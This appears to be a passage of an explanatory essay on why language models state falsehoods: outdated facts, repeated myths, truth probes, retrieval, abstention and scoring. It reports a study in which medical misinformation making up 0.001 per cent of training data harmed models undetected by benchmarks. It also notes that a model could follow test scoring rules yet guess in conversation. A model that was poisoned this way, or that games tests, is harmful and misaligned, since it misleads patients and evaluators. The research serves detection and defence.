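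*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows that this incentive is enough to make a one-layer transformer separate true statements from false ones. In its training data, true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned the distinction, which lowered its loss on the text that followed. The researchers also found supporting evidence in pretrained models. The same incentive could contribute to runs of false claims in long answers, because a model that has just stated a falsehood is continuing text that looks like the work of an unreliable author.

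Developers can also mark the source of each document during training. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put the web address before each document for the first 90 per cent of pretraining. Adding a suitable address to a prompt could then steer the model's behaviour. The paper's tests suggest that the addresses help mainly by grouping documents from the same source. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that the addresses improved results on test tasks only when prompts included five worked examples, and couldn't reproduce the earlier results. How well a model uses such labels therefore seems to depend on details of the training and the prompt.

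### Statements that used to be true

Many contradictions arise because the world changes and old pages stay in the corpus. If 800 pages name a former prime minister as the current one and 200 name her successor, a model that ignores dates will give the former prime minister a probability of 0.8. Greedy decoding won't correct this, because it picks the most probable name, and the outdated pages all give the same one.

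van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, tested two OLMo 2 base models whose pretraining data ended in December 2023. The models completed sentences about 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Winter Olympics. They gave the answer that was current at the end of their data in 4 per cent of cases, a real but older answer in 81 per cent and an invented one in 15 per cent.

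Base models learn from verb tenses in their corpus when that corpus ends. After "In 1960 there", a model gives most of its probability to the past tense, and after a year in the future it favours the present or future tense. In 13 base models, the year at which the tense switched differed from the end of the training data by ten months on average. In both OLMo 2 models, that year moved forward by two years when pretraining changed to a second mixture of text, and counts of years and tenses in the two mixtures shifted in the same direction.

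The models didn't apply this information consistently. When van Adrichem and colleagues had the OLMo 2 base models complete sentences that stated the current year, the average answers were between 2011 and 2016. The most frequent year in phrases such as "In 2008" was 2008 in the first mixture and 2010 in the second. So although the corpus extended to 2023, much of the text the models learned to imitate was considerably older.

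Outdated facts can also persist in specialised fields. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) reports that models repeated outdated medical findings and often cited ten-year-old reviews. The researchers counted mentions of studies from different years in Dolma and suggest that older studies may have a stronger influence because the corpus mentions them more often. They did not test this explanation by changing the corpus.

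A model can give an outdated answer even when it contains the newer fact. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) tests four base models on 8,746 cases in which one person succeeded another in a position. Where a model favoured the earlier holder but the researchers could elicit the later one, adding a date to the prompt produced the newer answer 61 to 81 per cent of the time. Changing the activity of a single layer reversed the answer in 72 to 85 per cent of cases. However, the researchers knew in advance which cases involved a conflict, and automatic methods for finding such cases performed poorly.

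Phan and Nguyen (2026), in *ViAdminShift*, tested 67 models on Vietnam's reduction of its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025, which made many facts outdated at once. At least 20 of the models knew about the reform, but 14 of those gave the new province alone in no more than 11 per cent of their answers to plain questions about old addresses. When the questions included a date after the reform, this share rose to as much as 100 per cent. The models were deployed, so post-training may have affected their answers, but the errors fit a corpus that contains many years of addresses from before the reform and only a few months from after it.

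The position of the date also mattered. With reasoning off and the current date in the system prompt (the standing instructions before a user's question), 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68 to 100 per cent of answers. With reasoning on and the date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. Because both conditions changed at once, this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

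In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) pretrained separate networks on two-year portions of a corpus from 2013 to 2024. When a question comes with a date, their system combines only the networks whose training text ended by then. With this restriction, errors caused by using later knowledge fell by up to 15 per cent. A question about the present still uses the networks trained on old text, so the system has to give the newer ones enough weight to avoid an outdated answer.

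## When the same falsehood is repeated

Unlike outdated information, many popular beliefs were never true, and a corpus may repeat them more often than it corrects them. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. The largest version answered that you may develop arthritis, when in fact nothing in particular happens. The paper calls this kind of answer an imitative falsehood, meaning a false answer that has a high probability in the model's training text.

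Suppose that 90 per cent of the texts that answer this question mention arthritis and 10 per cent give the correct answer. A model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 and is wrong half the time. As it learns the proportions in the corpus, its loss falls to 0.33 and its error rate rises to 90 per cent. A model that gave the correct answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 2.08, so training would raise the probability it gives the myth.

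When a birthday is missing from the corpus, a user can tell that a model is guessing from its low probabilities and changing answers. Here, two sampled answers agree 82 per cent of the time, and greedy decoding always produces the myth. The model assigns the false answer about the same probability as it would a well-known fact. Kalai and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it assumes an error-free corpus.

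Good average calibration doesn't rule out such errors either. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and assigns each answer a probability of 0.9, and 50 of the questions concern myths that it gets wrong. It is still calibrated if it answers 900 of the other 950 correctly.

### Larger models and popular misconceptions

TruthfulQA has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. They tested the first batch on the 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 and dropped the questions it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

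An answer counted as true only if it was literally true, so a claim about the personalities of Libras counted as false. "No comment" counted as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so the researchers also judged whether each answer was informative.

A person with internet access gave true answers to 94 per cent of a sample of the questions. The largest GPT-3 achieved the best model result, 58 per cent, with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. With an ordinary question-and-answer prompt, the same model scored 20 per cent, well below the smallest GPT-3. The last column of the table shows the share of informative answers that were true.

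| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | Informative answers that were true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

Lin and colleagues concluded that larger models were less truthful, a trend they call inverse scaling, but the last column hardly changes. The smallest model scored higher mainly because it often gave uninformative answers. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, it answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest model answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

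In a second test, the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to a fixed list of true and false answers, so empty answers can't explain the results. Larger models did worse on this test too. In the GPT-Neo/J family, the model with 6 billion parameters was 12 per cent less truthful than the one with 125 million. Larger models did shift probability towards the false answers, although the scores for written answers exaggerate the change.

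The selection of questions doesn't explain the trend either. On the 380 untested questions, the average truth score fell from 0.38 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.28 for the largest. The researchers also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and larger models did better than smaller ones on these versions. Rewording the original questions made little difference. These checks make imitation the most likely cause of many of the errors, but none of them measured how often the false answers appear in the training text.

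### What happened to the trend

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report results for newer models, including InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and Gopher, whose pretraining text came more from scientific sources. Among the largest of these, truthfulness rose with size, reversing the inverse scaling seen in earlier models. Anthropic's model showed this rise only after further training to behave as if its prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless answers; without that training, its truthfulness fell with size.

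A 2025 post from the benchmark's developers, *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*, reports that scores now seem to improve with size even among base models, though it is unclear whether this also holds when models write their own answers without examples. Base models still score well below chat models of similar general ability, which suggests that post-training accounts for much of the improvement.

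This reversal is consistent with the theory. A model that predicts text well gives the answer most common in texts like its prompt, and a question about cracking knuckles may now appear mostly in articles that correct the myth. A larger model could be better at recognising such an article. Developers have also changed what they put into pretraining, and the benchmark's questions have spread online. *BenchMarker* (2026), an audit of multiple-choice tests, detected online 47 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions it sampled. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much each of these changes contributed.

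Critics also found ways to score well without knowing anything about the misconceptions. In the original multiple-choice version, several wrong options often paraphrased one another, so a test-taker could pick the odd one out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6 per cent with the question hidden. The developers responded with a version that offers one true and one false answer. They found that models performed similarly on both versions, so earlier models had probably not exploited the weakness much.

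The new version has a similar weakness. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on six surface features of the answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negative words. It labelled 68.9 per cent of the answers correctly without seeing the questions. The number of negative words was the most useful feature, which fits Joshi and colleagues' remark about how often "no" is the right answer. After the researchers removed the pairs that contributed most to this weakness, the classifier's accuracy fell to 52.2 per cent on the remaining 476 of 790 pairs.

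*HalluLens* (2025) reports that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are also wrong or out of date. An outside researcher whom Lin and colleagues had asked to check 100 questions disagreed with 7 per cent of the answers. TruthfulQA nevertheless remains a standard test in September 2026, and Namjoo and colleagues find it in widely used evaluation software. A high score today could reflect a corpus that corrects more myths, but it could also reflect post-training, exposure to the questions or clues in their wording.

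### False medical statements in training data

In a *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular public training dataset, to test its effect on language models. According to NYU Langone, the medical centre where the research team works, corrupting 0.001 per cent of the training data in this way led to a significantly greater risk of medical harm. TruthfulQA can't show the effect of false statements in the corpus directly, because its developers did not change the corpus.

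The most popular open-source medical benchmarks did not distinguish the corrupted models from the others. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary from AHRQ PSNet, also concludes that a small amount of medical misinformation can produce models that endanger patients.

False text that makes up only 0.001 per cent of a corpus can still mislead a model, because its effect on a particular question depends on its share of the texts that answer that question. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001 per cent is a million tokens. If the corpus had half a million tokens of accurate text on the same topic, a model that matched the proportions would favour the false version by two to one. The same million tokens would hardly affect the model's answers on a topic with a billion tokens of accurate text.

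This may also be why the benchmarks did not detect the damage. Suppose only five of a test's 1,000 questions concern the corrupted topics. Even if the model gets all five wrong, its score falls by at most half a percentage point. That is well within the test's random variation, which is about 1.5 points for a model that gets 60 per cent right. An auditor would have to ask about the affected topics to find the damage.

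Alber and colleagues also checked models' output against a database of medical relationships. In a simulation, this method caught 91.9 per cent of the malicious content. The database provides evidence from outside the corrupted text, so the method can work even when a model's own confidence is misleading.

### How often real text is wrong

*Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* sampled 700 facts at random from the English Wikipedia of November 2024. Software searched for passages that contradicted them and flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of these. At least 3.3 per cent of the encyclopaedia's facts therefore contradict another passage, with a 99 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 5.0 per cent.

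In one case, an article correctly states that a French nobleman received the duchy of Châtellerault in 1515, while a table elsewhere dates the title 23 years earlier, to the year of his birth. The sample could include either side of such a contradiction, so the share of false facts could be lower than 3.3 per cent. If exactly one side of each contradiction were wrong and the sample were equally likely to include either, the contradictions would imply that about 1.6 per cent of facts are false.

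The method also misses any falsehood that Wikipedia repeats consistently, and those are the errors a model is most likely to learn with confidence. Many of the contradictions it finds are small slips. In a larger collection of 331 inconsistent facts, 55 per cent were numerical, and 42 per cent of these were off by one, often in a date.

Newspaper corrections report similar slips. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) classifies 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper *Nikkei* published between 2020 and 2023, and finds 121 errors in words and 79 in numbers. Some writers had chosen the wrong character from several with the same pronunciation. Such slips seldom recur in the same form on other pages, so they should have little effect on a model's most probable answer if the correct version is common.

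An older comparison in *Nature*, cited in *Can we cite Wikipedia?* (2025), found about four errors per science article in Wikipedia and three in the Encyclopædia Britannica. These figures can't be applied to a whole web corpus, most of which comes from less carefully edited pages.

Copying can turn a mistake into a persistent falsehood. *Can we cite Wikipedia?* describes how medical writers cited "Dr. O. Uplavici", who never existed, for 50 years. In 1887, Jaroslav Hlava published a Czech article called "O úplavici" ("About Dysentery"), and the journal left out his name. Later writers mistook the title for the author's name. If a model were trained on their papers, its data would contain the same false name in one reference after another, with no disagreement to lower its confidence.

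### Errors written by machines

A model's mistakes can enter later corpora when people publish its output. Suppose a model's training corpus doesn't include Brenda Johnston's birthplace, and the model invents Portland when writing her biography. If somebody puts the biography online and other sites copy it, the next corpus contains multiple copies of the false birthplace.

Machine-written text can also strengthen errors that are already common. Suppose that 60 per cent of texts on a question give one false answer and 40 per cent give the true one. A model that matches these proportions but samples at a temperature of 0.5 gives the false answer 69 per cent of the time. If half of the next corpus's texts on the question come from this model and half from people who write as before, the share of false answers rises to 65 per cent. If this repeats with each new model, the share levels off at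 75 per cent. Without the human-written texts, it would approach 100 per cent.

When the truth starts with 60 per cent, the same process favours the truth instead. At a temperature of 1, the shares would not change. In practice, the effect depends on how much machine-written text a corpus contains, which questions that text answers and how much of it developers filter out.

Alber and colleagues' study provides some direct evidence that training on machine-written falsehoods can harm a model, because they used a language model to write the false medical text. But they added that text to the training data deliberately, so their result doesn't show how much harm comes from mistakes that people publish without noticing.

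### Errors that appear in every sample

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats whenever it answers the same question. They took each model's greedy answer, sampled 15 more at a temperature of 0.5, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. On science questions, the number of such errors stayed about the same or rose slightly as post-trained Qwen and Llama models grew from 1 to 72 billion parameters, while errors that varied between samples became much less common.

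The researchers then tested how well several methods separated four models' errors from their correct answers on two sets of questions. The scores run from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether an answer is correct.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
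| Model's own judgement of the answer | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.86–0.92 | 0.69–0.79 |

The failure of semantic entropy is almost entirely due to how Tan and colleagues chose the errors. Semantic entropy measures disagreement between samples, and they chose errors on which the samples agreed. The low temperature also hides some of the model's uncertainty. If a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 0.8 and one alternative 0.2, the chance that 15 samples all give the wrong answer is about 4 per cent at a temperature of 1, but 40 per cent at 0.5. The probes' lower scores are more informative, because Tan and colleagues did not use internal activity to choose the errors.

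These errors need not come from imitated misconceptions, though they behave as we would expect if they did. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6 per cent of cases. We would expect more overlap if most of these errors came from falsehoods common across the web, although Llama, the larger model, may have learned some of the corrections. Tan and colleagues mention misconceptions in the training data and biases from post-training as possible causes, but they tested neither.

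The lack of overlap helps with detection. Adding a probe that reads a second model's activity as it processes the same answer raised detection scores for self-consistent errors in every comparison. A falsehood that both models had learned would be harder to catch this way.

### Whether the model also represents the truth

A model that repeats a myth may still contain the correct answer, because it needs that answer to predict any articles in its corpus that correct the myth. Small transformers separated truth from falsehood internally in experiments by Joshi and colleagues and by Ravfogel and colleagues.

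The usual method for larger models is to collect statements that people have labelled true or false, record a model's activity as it processes them, and train a linear classifier on that activity to separate the true statements from the false ones. The direction the classifier finds is a candidate for a representation of truth. If the classifier also works on new topics, it has probably learned more than the answers to particular questions. The classifiers in Tan and colleagues' study worked fairly well on a different set of questions, so some of what they had learned was general.

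But a classifier can succeed by detecting a feature that happens to accompany truth in its training examples. Namjoo and colleagues trained classifiers on the internal representations of nine language models and text encoders, using TruthfulQA's true and false answers. They then had a language model write 131 new questions about misconceptions and reverse the usual clues in the answers, so that the false ones were longer, more hedged and began with a negation. Five of the nine classifiers did worse than guessing, and the one based on Llama-3.2-3B chose the true answer only 27 per cent of the time.

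After training on the 476 cleaned pairs, the Llama classifier scored 45 per cent, still no better than guessing, while the best of the nine reached 73 per cent. The first set of classifiers had therefore partly learned to recognise the style of a correction. The models and the training set were small, so a better probe might find a more reliable signal. But a high score on ordinary true and false statements is weak evidence of a general representation of truth unless the researchers have also tested misleading wording.

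We can also test what a model has learned by changing its prompt. When Lin and colleagues prompted the largest GPT-3 to be truthful, its share of true answers rose from 20 to 58 per cent. The share that was both true and informative rose only from 18 to 21 per cent, so most of the improvement came from answers that avoided the question. This result gives little sign that the model had learned many correct answers alongside the myths, though the prompt may have been a poor way to bring them out. Lin and colleagues thought it would be hard to decide whether a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give.

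A base model predicts what a text would say, and a good prediction of a forum post about knuckles may differ from a good prediction of a medical leaflet. Representing the correct answer can help the model predict the leaflet without affecting its prediction of the post, so finding the truth in its internal activity would not show that it believes one thing and says another. If the corpus contains only the false version, as with Dr. Uplavici before anyone noticed the mistake, representing the truth would not improve the model's predictions in training.

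## What lowers the error rate of a base model

A remedy for one cause of false statements may not help with another. A larger model can store more of the facts in its corpus, for example, but it can't learn a birthday that isn't in it.

### Larger models and more text

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PretrainRL*, tested base models on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters answered 13, 16 and 19 per cent of the questions correctly, respectively. At that rate, each doubling in size adds three or four percentage points. Llama3-8B answered 24 per cent correctly, more than the largest of these Qwen3 models, so differences in training can matter more than a moderate difference in size.

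Adding text supplies some missing facts and repeats others, but it also brings in new rare ones. In the earlier example of an endless list of facts with long-tailed frequencies, a corpus ten times as large contains about eight times as many different facts, most of which still appear only once. A model would need roughly eight times the space to store them all.

The larger corpus does help with facts that the smaller one already contained, because a fact that appeared once will appear about ten times. On the curve that Christoph and colleagues fitted to their larger LLaMA model, this would lower the error rate from 81 to 66 per cent. Whether users notice the improvement depends on how often they ask about these facts rather than the rare ones that the larger corpus adds.

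### Repeating chosen facts

Developers can also choose which facts to repeat in training. When Miao and Kearns repeated some of their training examples, the model made fewer false statements in free text but learned nothing about anyone else. Liu and colleagues also repeated facts, and added a second step to keep common answers from displacing rare ones. In their example, statements that Brand A's shoes are red appear in a corpus 1,000 times as often as statements that Brand B's are blue, and the model learns to answer "red" for both.

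Their method, PretrainRL, first collects the model's likely answers to each question by beam search, a decoding method that keeps several of the most probable continuations. For each kind of question, such as who directed a film, it then lists the 20 wrong answers that come up most often. Each training example pairs the correct answer with a wrong one from this list. The loss for an example is

L = −log σ(β·log(π(o⁺)/π₀(o⁺)) − β·log(π(o⁻)/π₀(o⁻))) − λ·log π(x),

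where o⁺ is the correct answer, o⁻ the wrong one and x the whole true statement. π is the probability from the model in training, π₀ the probability from the original model, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The constant β, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.1, controls the strength of the first term, and λ is the weight of the second.

The first term, a preference loss, falls when the correct answer becomes more probable relative to the wrong one. This can happen without the model learning the correct answer. Cutting the probability of the wrong answer from 0.5 to 0.05 lowers the term from 0.69 to 0.58, and so does raising the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.1. The second term, the ordinary pretraining loss, falls only if the true statement becomes more probable.

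The table gives the share of PopQA questions that each model answered correctly. Training with the ordinary loss alone amounts to repeating the facts.

| Base model | Before | Preference loss alone | Ordinary loss alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13% | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16% | 13% | 39% | 49% |
| Llama3-8B | 24% | 16% | 13% | 50% |

The combination did best for all three models. Repetition alone lowered Llama3-8B's score, which is hard to explain because the training data contained the answers. On a second set of questions, repetition alone raised the same model's accuracy from 28 to 53 per cent, and the combination raised it to 65 per cent.

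Liu and colleagues tested the models on the same questions they had trained them on. The scores therefore show how well a model memorised those facts, not whether it would make fewer errors about others. Even Qwen3-14B, which reached 63 per cent with the combined method, missed more than a third of the PopQA facts after training on them. Gains were smaller on EntityQuestions, a much larger collection, where Qwen3-4B improved from 16 to 28 per cent and Qwen3-8B from 21 to 31 per cent. The gains may have been smaller because the models had to store more facts in the same space, or because the researchers repeated each fact fewer times and used a lower learning rate.

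The training also lowered Qwen3-4B's score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 72 to 66 per cent, and its score on school mathematics problems from 84 to 81 per cent. Liu and colleagues see no noticeable decline in general ability, but six points on BBH is a sizeable loss. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the BBH score far more, to 4 per cent.

The researchers also think the model often already contains the right answer. Before training, the correct answer was among Qwen3-4B's 50 candidates for 32 per cent of PopQA questions, although it ranked first for only 13 per cent. But being among the candidates is weak evidence of knowledge. When the researchers asked what Yungay is the capital of, "Yungay Province" ranked 29th with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³, and a model could produce that name just by copying a word from the question.

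Despite its name, PretrainRL is a short round of further training on a finished base model. Liu and colleagues argue that it should come before post-training, because a model learns new facts more easily then. But the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B improved nearly as much as the base model, from 11 to 33 per cent. Other evidence suggests that teaching facts late can be risky. Gekhman and colleagues (2024), cited by Kalai and colleagues, found that fine-tuning on new information can lower the hallucination rate at first and raise it later.

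### Leaving facts out

Developers can also free space by deleting copied documents. This saves training time, but it can leave a fact that appeared twice with only one appearance, making it a singleton. Developers could limit this loss by restating chosen facts in new words after the deletion.

Pruning goes further and removes facts that the model would otherwise have to store. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) show that this can make better use of limited memory. Whether it lowers the overall error rate depends on what people ask. Suppose a corpus contains two million birthdays and the model has room for one million. If it divides its memory evenly, it will get at least 39 per cent of the birthdays wrong. If developers delete half of them, the model can store the rest exactly, but it will be wrong about nearly everyone else. Pruning then lowers the error rate only if more than about 61 per cent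 of questions concern people whose birthdays remain.

Real networks may benefit more than this calculation suggests, because overloading a network can make it learn less in total. This happened with the smallest adapter in Wang, Xu and Guo's experiments.

Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* that automated filters for low-quality text may mistake rare, useful documents for bad ones. If a filter wrongly removes 20 per cent of good pages at random, a fact that appears on only one page has a 20 per cent chance of disappearing, while a fact on five pages has a 0.03 per cent chance. The filter is therefore most likely to remove the facts that are already hardest for models to learn.

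### Random noise and fluent falsehoods

Besides false statements, web text contains noise such as garbled passages and repeated boilerplate. According to Guo and colleagues, earlier work by Allen-Zhu and Li found that such noise can reduce the amount of knowledge a model stores, in some cases by a factor of 20. Removing the noise can therefore reduce errors about facts the corpus contains. Guo and colleagues also cite a study by Ru and colleagues (2025), which asked whether developers have to filter out random noise, as evidence that noise can destabilise training and worsen results on later tasks.

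In principle, a model can learn to ignore random text. Suppose 15 per cent of training sequences consist of tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,304. A token with a probability of 1 per cent in ordinary text is about 500 times as likely to appear in ordinary text as in a random sequence. After one such token, the chance that the sequence is random falls from 15 to 0.04 per cent, so an ideal model would predict the rest of the sequence almost as if the training data contained no noise. A real network still uses some of its training steps on the noise and has to learn to tell it from ordinary text.

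Guo and colleagues tried to prepare networks for this with a short stage of training before pretraining. They generated sequences from 1,000 small recurrent networks with random, fixed parameters. Recurrent networks produce each token from a running summary of the earlier ones, so although the sequences look like noise, each token depends on those before it. The researchers trained a billion-parameter model on 65 million of these tokens, then pretrained it on web text with added noise. It reached an ordinary model's final loss with up to 49 per cent fewer tokens of text.

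In smaller models, a preparatory stage on completely random tokens brought almost no benefit, so the structure of the sequences seems to matter. During noisy pretraining, the prepared models gradually learned to attend less to earlier corrupted tokens when processing later ones.

Guo and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text, not how many facts they recalled. A lower loss may leave more of the network's capacity for facts, but their experiments don't test this. There is also little reason to expect the method to help with popular misconceptions, because a false claim such as "cracking your knuckles causes arthritis" is grammatical, predictable and similar to true sentences about health.

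Removing false sentences from the pretraining data requires a filter that can distinguish them from true ones. Even an accurate filter may not change the model's most probable answer. Suppose that 90 per cent of the texts on a question repeat a myth and the rest are correct, and a filter removes 80 per cent of the false texts and 10 per cent of the correct ones. The myth still appears in two-thirds of the remaining texts, so greedy decoding still produces it. The filter would have to remove more than 90 per cent of the false texts for the correct ones to outnumber them. A filter that looks for contradictions between pages would also miss errors on which the pages agree. Filtering also can't add missing facts, such as a birthday that never appeared in the corpus.

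### Looking facts up

In retrieval, software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can read the answer instead of recalling it from its parameters. Xu and colleagues note that this reduces the need to store every fact in the network. Retrieval also helps with rare facts, because a single page can be enough, and developers can update the collection without retraining the model.

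The remaining errors occur when the search fails, the source is wrong or the model misreads it. Suppose the search finds a relevant page for 90 per cent of questions, 98 per cent of those pages are right, and the model copies the answer correctly 99 per cent of the time. The model will then answer 87 per cent of the questions correctly. If it abstains whenever the search fails, it will answer just under 3 per cent falsely. If it guesses instead, it will also answer almost all of the remaining 10 per cent falsely.

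Retrieval works best in a model that can also decline to answer, because a search can't find some facts, such as a birthday that was never published. A search can also return several pages that repeat a misconception the model learned in training.

### Declining to answer

On 11 November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chat models what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund and DeepSeek suggested "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three answers were wrong, and no model replied "I don't know".

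Post-training can teach a model to abstain in such cases. Liu and colleagues object that this only conceals the problem and can make models "lazy", so that they refuse too often. They are right that abstaining adds no knowledge, but it does avoid stating a falsehood. When a fact is missing from the training data, abstaining may be the best a model can do without looking the fact up.

The number of correct answers a model loses by abstaining depends on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions, and its confidence is 0.95 on 40 of them, 0.70 on 20 and 0.10 on 40. If it answers everything, it gets 56 right and 44 wrong. If it answers only when its confidence is at least 0.75, it gets 38 right and two wrong, but leaves out 18 questions that it would have answered correctly.

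Xu and colleagues prove that if a model's confidence is calibrated, the share of true claims at or above any confidence threshold is at least as high as the threshold. For example, at least 75 per cent of the claims with a confidence of 0.75 or more are true. This doesn't guarantee that many claims will reach the threshold. A calibrated model can also repeat a myth with high confidence, as long as enough of its other confident claims are true.

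Base models are often well calibrated on short factual answers, so developers can use their probabilities to choose which questions a model should be trained to decline. But post-training often makes models overconfident, and training a model to abstain can itself make those probabilities less reliable, so developers may have to measure the model's uncertainty before post-training.

### Tests that reward guessing

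Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing after post-training partly because of how researchers score them. In 2025 they examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine, including MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench, mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers from 1 to 10, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a reasonable answer that contains a falsehood.

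Under right-or-wrong scoring, an answer with any chance of being correct has a higher expected score than an abstention. Kalai and colleagues show this with the SimpleQA results of two OpenAI models. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two points higher than the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini, although it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. If each error loses one point, o4-mini scores −51 and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −4. The newer model scores higher whenever the penalty per error is more than about 0.04 points.

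To discourage guesses with a confidence below some threshold t, Kalai and colleagues propose giving one point for a correct answer, none for an abstention and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for an error. An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3. An answer with an 80 per cent chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70 per cent chance is worth −0.2. The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but that would encourage guessing from a confidence of two-thirds. The 2026 article gives the correct value.

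Penalizing errors is an old idea that several national examinations have used. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and abstain when it isn't. They concede that ordinary users rarely say how confident they want a model to be. A model could therefore learn to follow the stated rule in tests and still guess in conversation.

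Changing the scores would affect post-training and which models developers release. It would not change the pretraining loss, so the base model would still assign probability to false dates.

### Recall and abstention in recent models

In their 2026 article, Kalai and colleagues tested four post-trained models on the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA. They also tried a check in which a model answers twice and then judges whether its answers are consistent. If they are, it gives the first answer; otherwise it abstains. The shares of wrong answers and abstentions in the table are calculated from the published scores with and without a one-point penalty, so rounding may put them off by about a point.

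| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right with check | Wrong with check | Abstained with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The researchers used default settings and did not aim for a controlled comparison of the models. The figures probably reflect recall more than web search, since a model that looked up every answer should have done much better. We can infer little from them about how often the base versions would abstain, because post-training can greatly change that rate.

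The check removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model. Grok 4 lost 13 percentage points of correct answers and 32 points of wrong ones. The check also takes three model calls per question instead of one. Most of the remaining wrong answers were ones the model had given consistently, the kind of error Tan and colleagues found hard to detect.

The check lowered all four models' accuracy. When the questions stated how the test would score abstentions and errors, the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, it instead picked the better of the two answers. This supports the claim that scoring affects which methods look worthwhile, though it doesn't show that developers would change their models in response. Stating the penalty wasn't enough to stop the models from guessing. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they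 would have done better by never answering.

Some newer tests take abstention into account. Jackson, Keating and colleagues built AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, for the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. The test's index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that gives as many wrong answers as right ones scores zero. The website Live in the Future reports that GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, the highest share at the time. It also reports a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten, which must be the share of the remaining questions that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining. If so, GPT-5.5 gave false answers to more than a third of all the questions and abstained on only about one in twenty.
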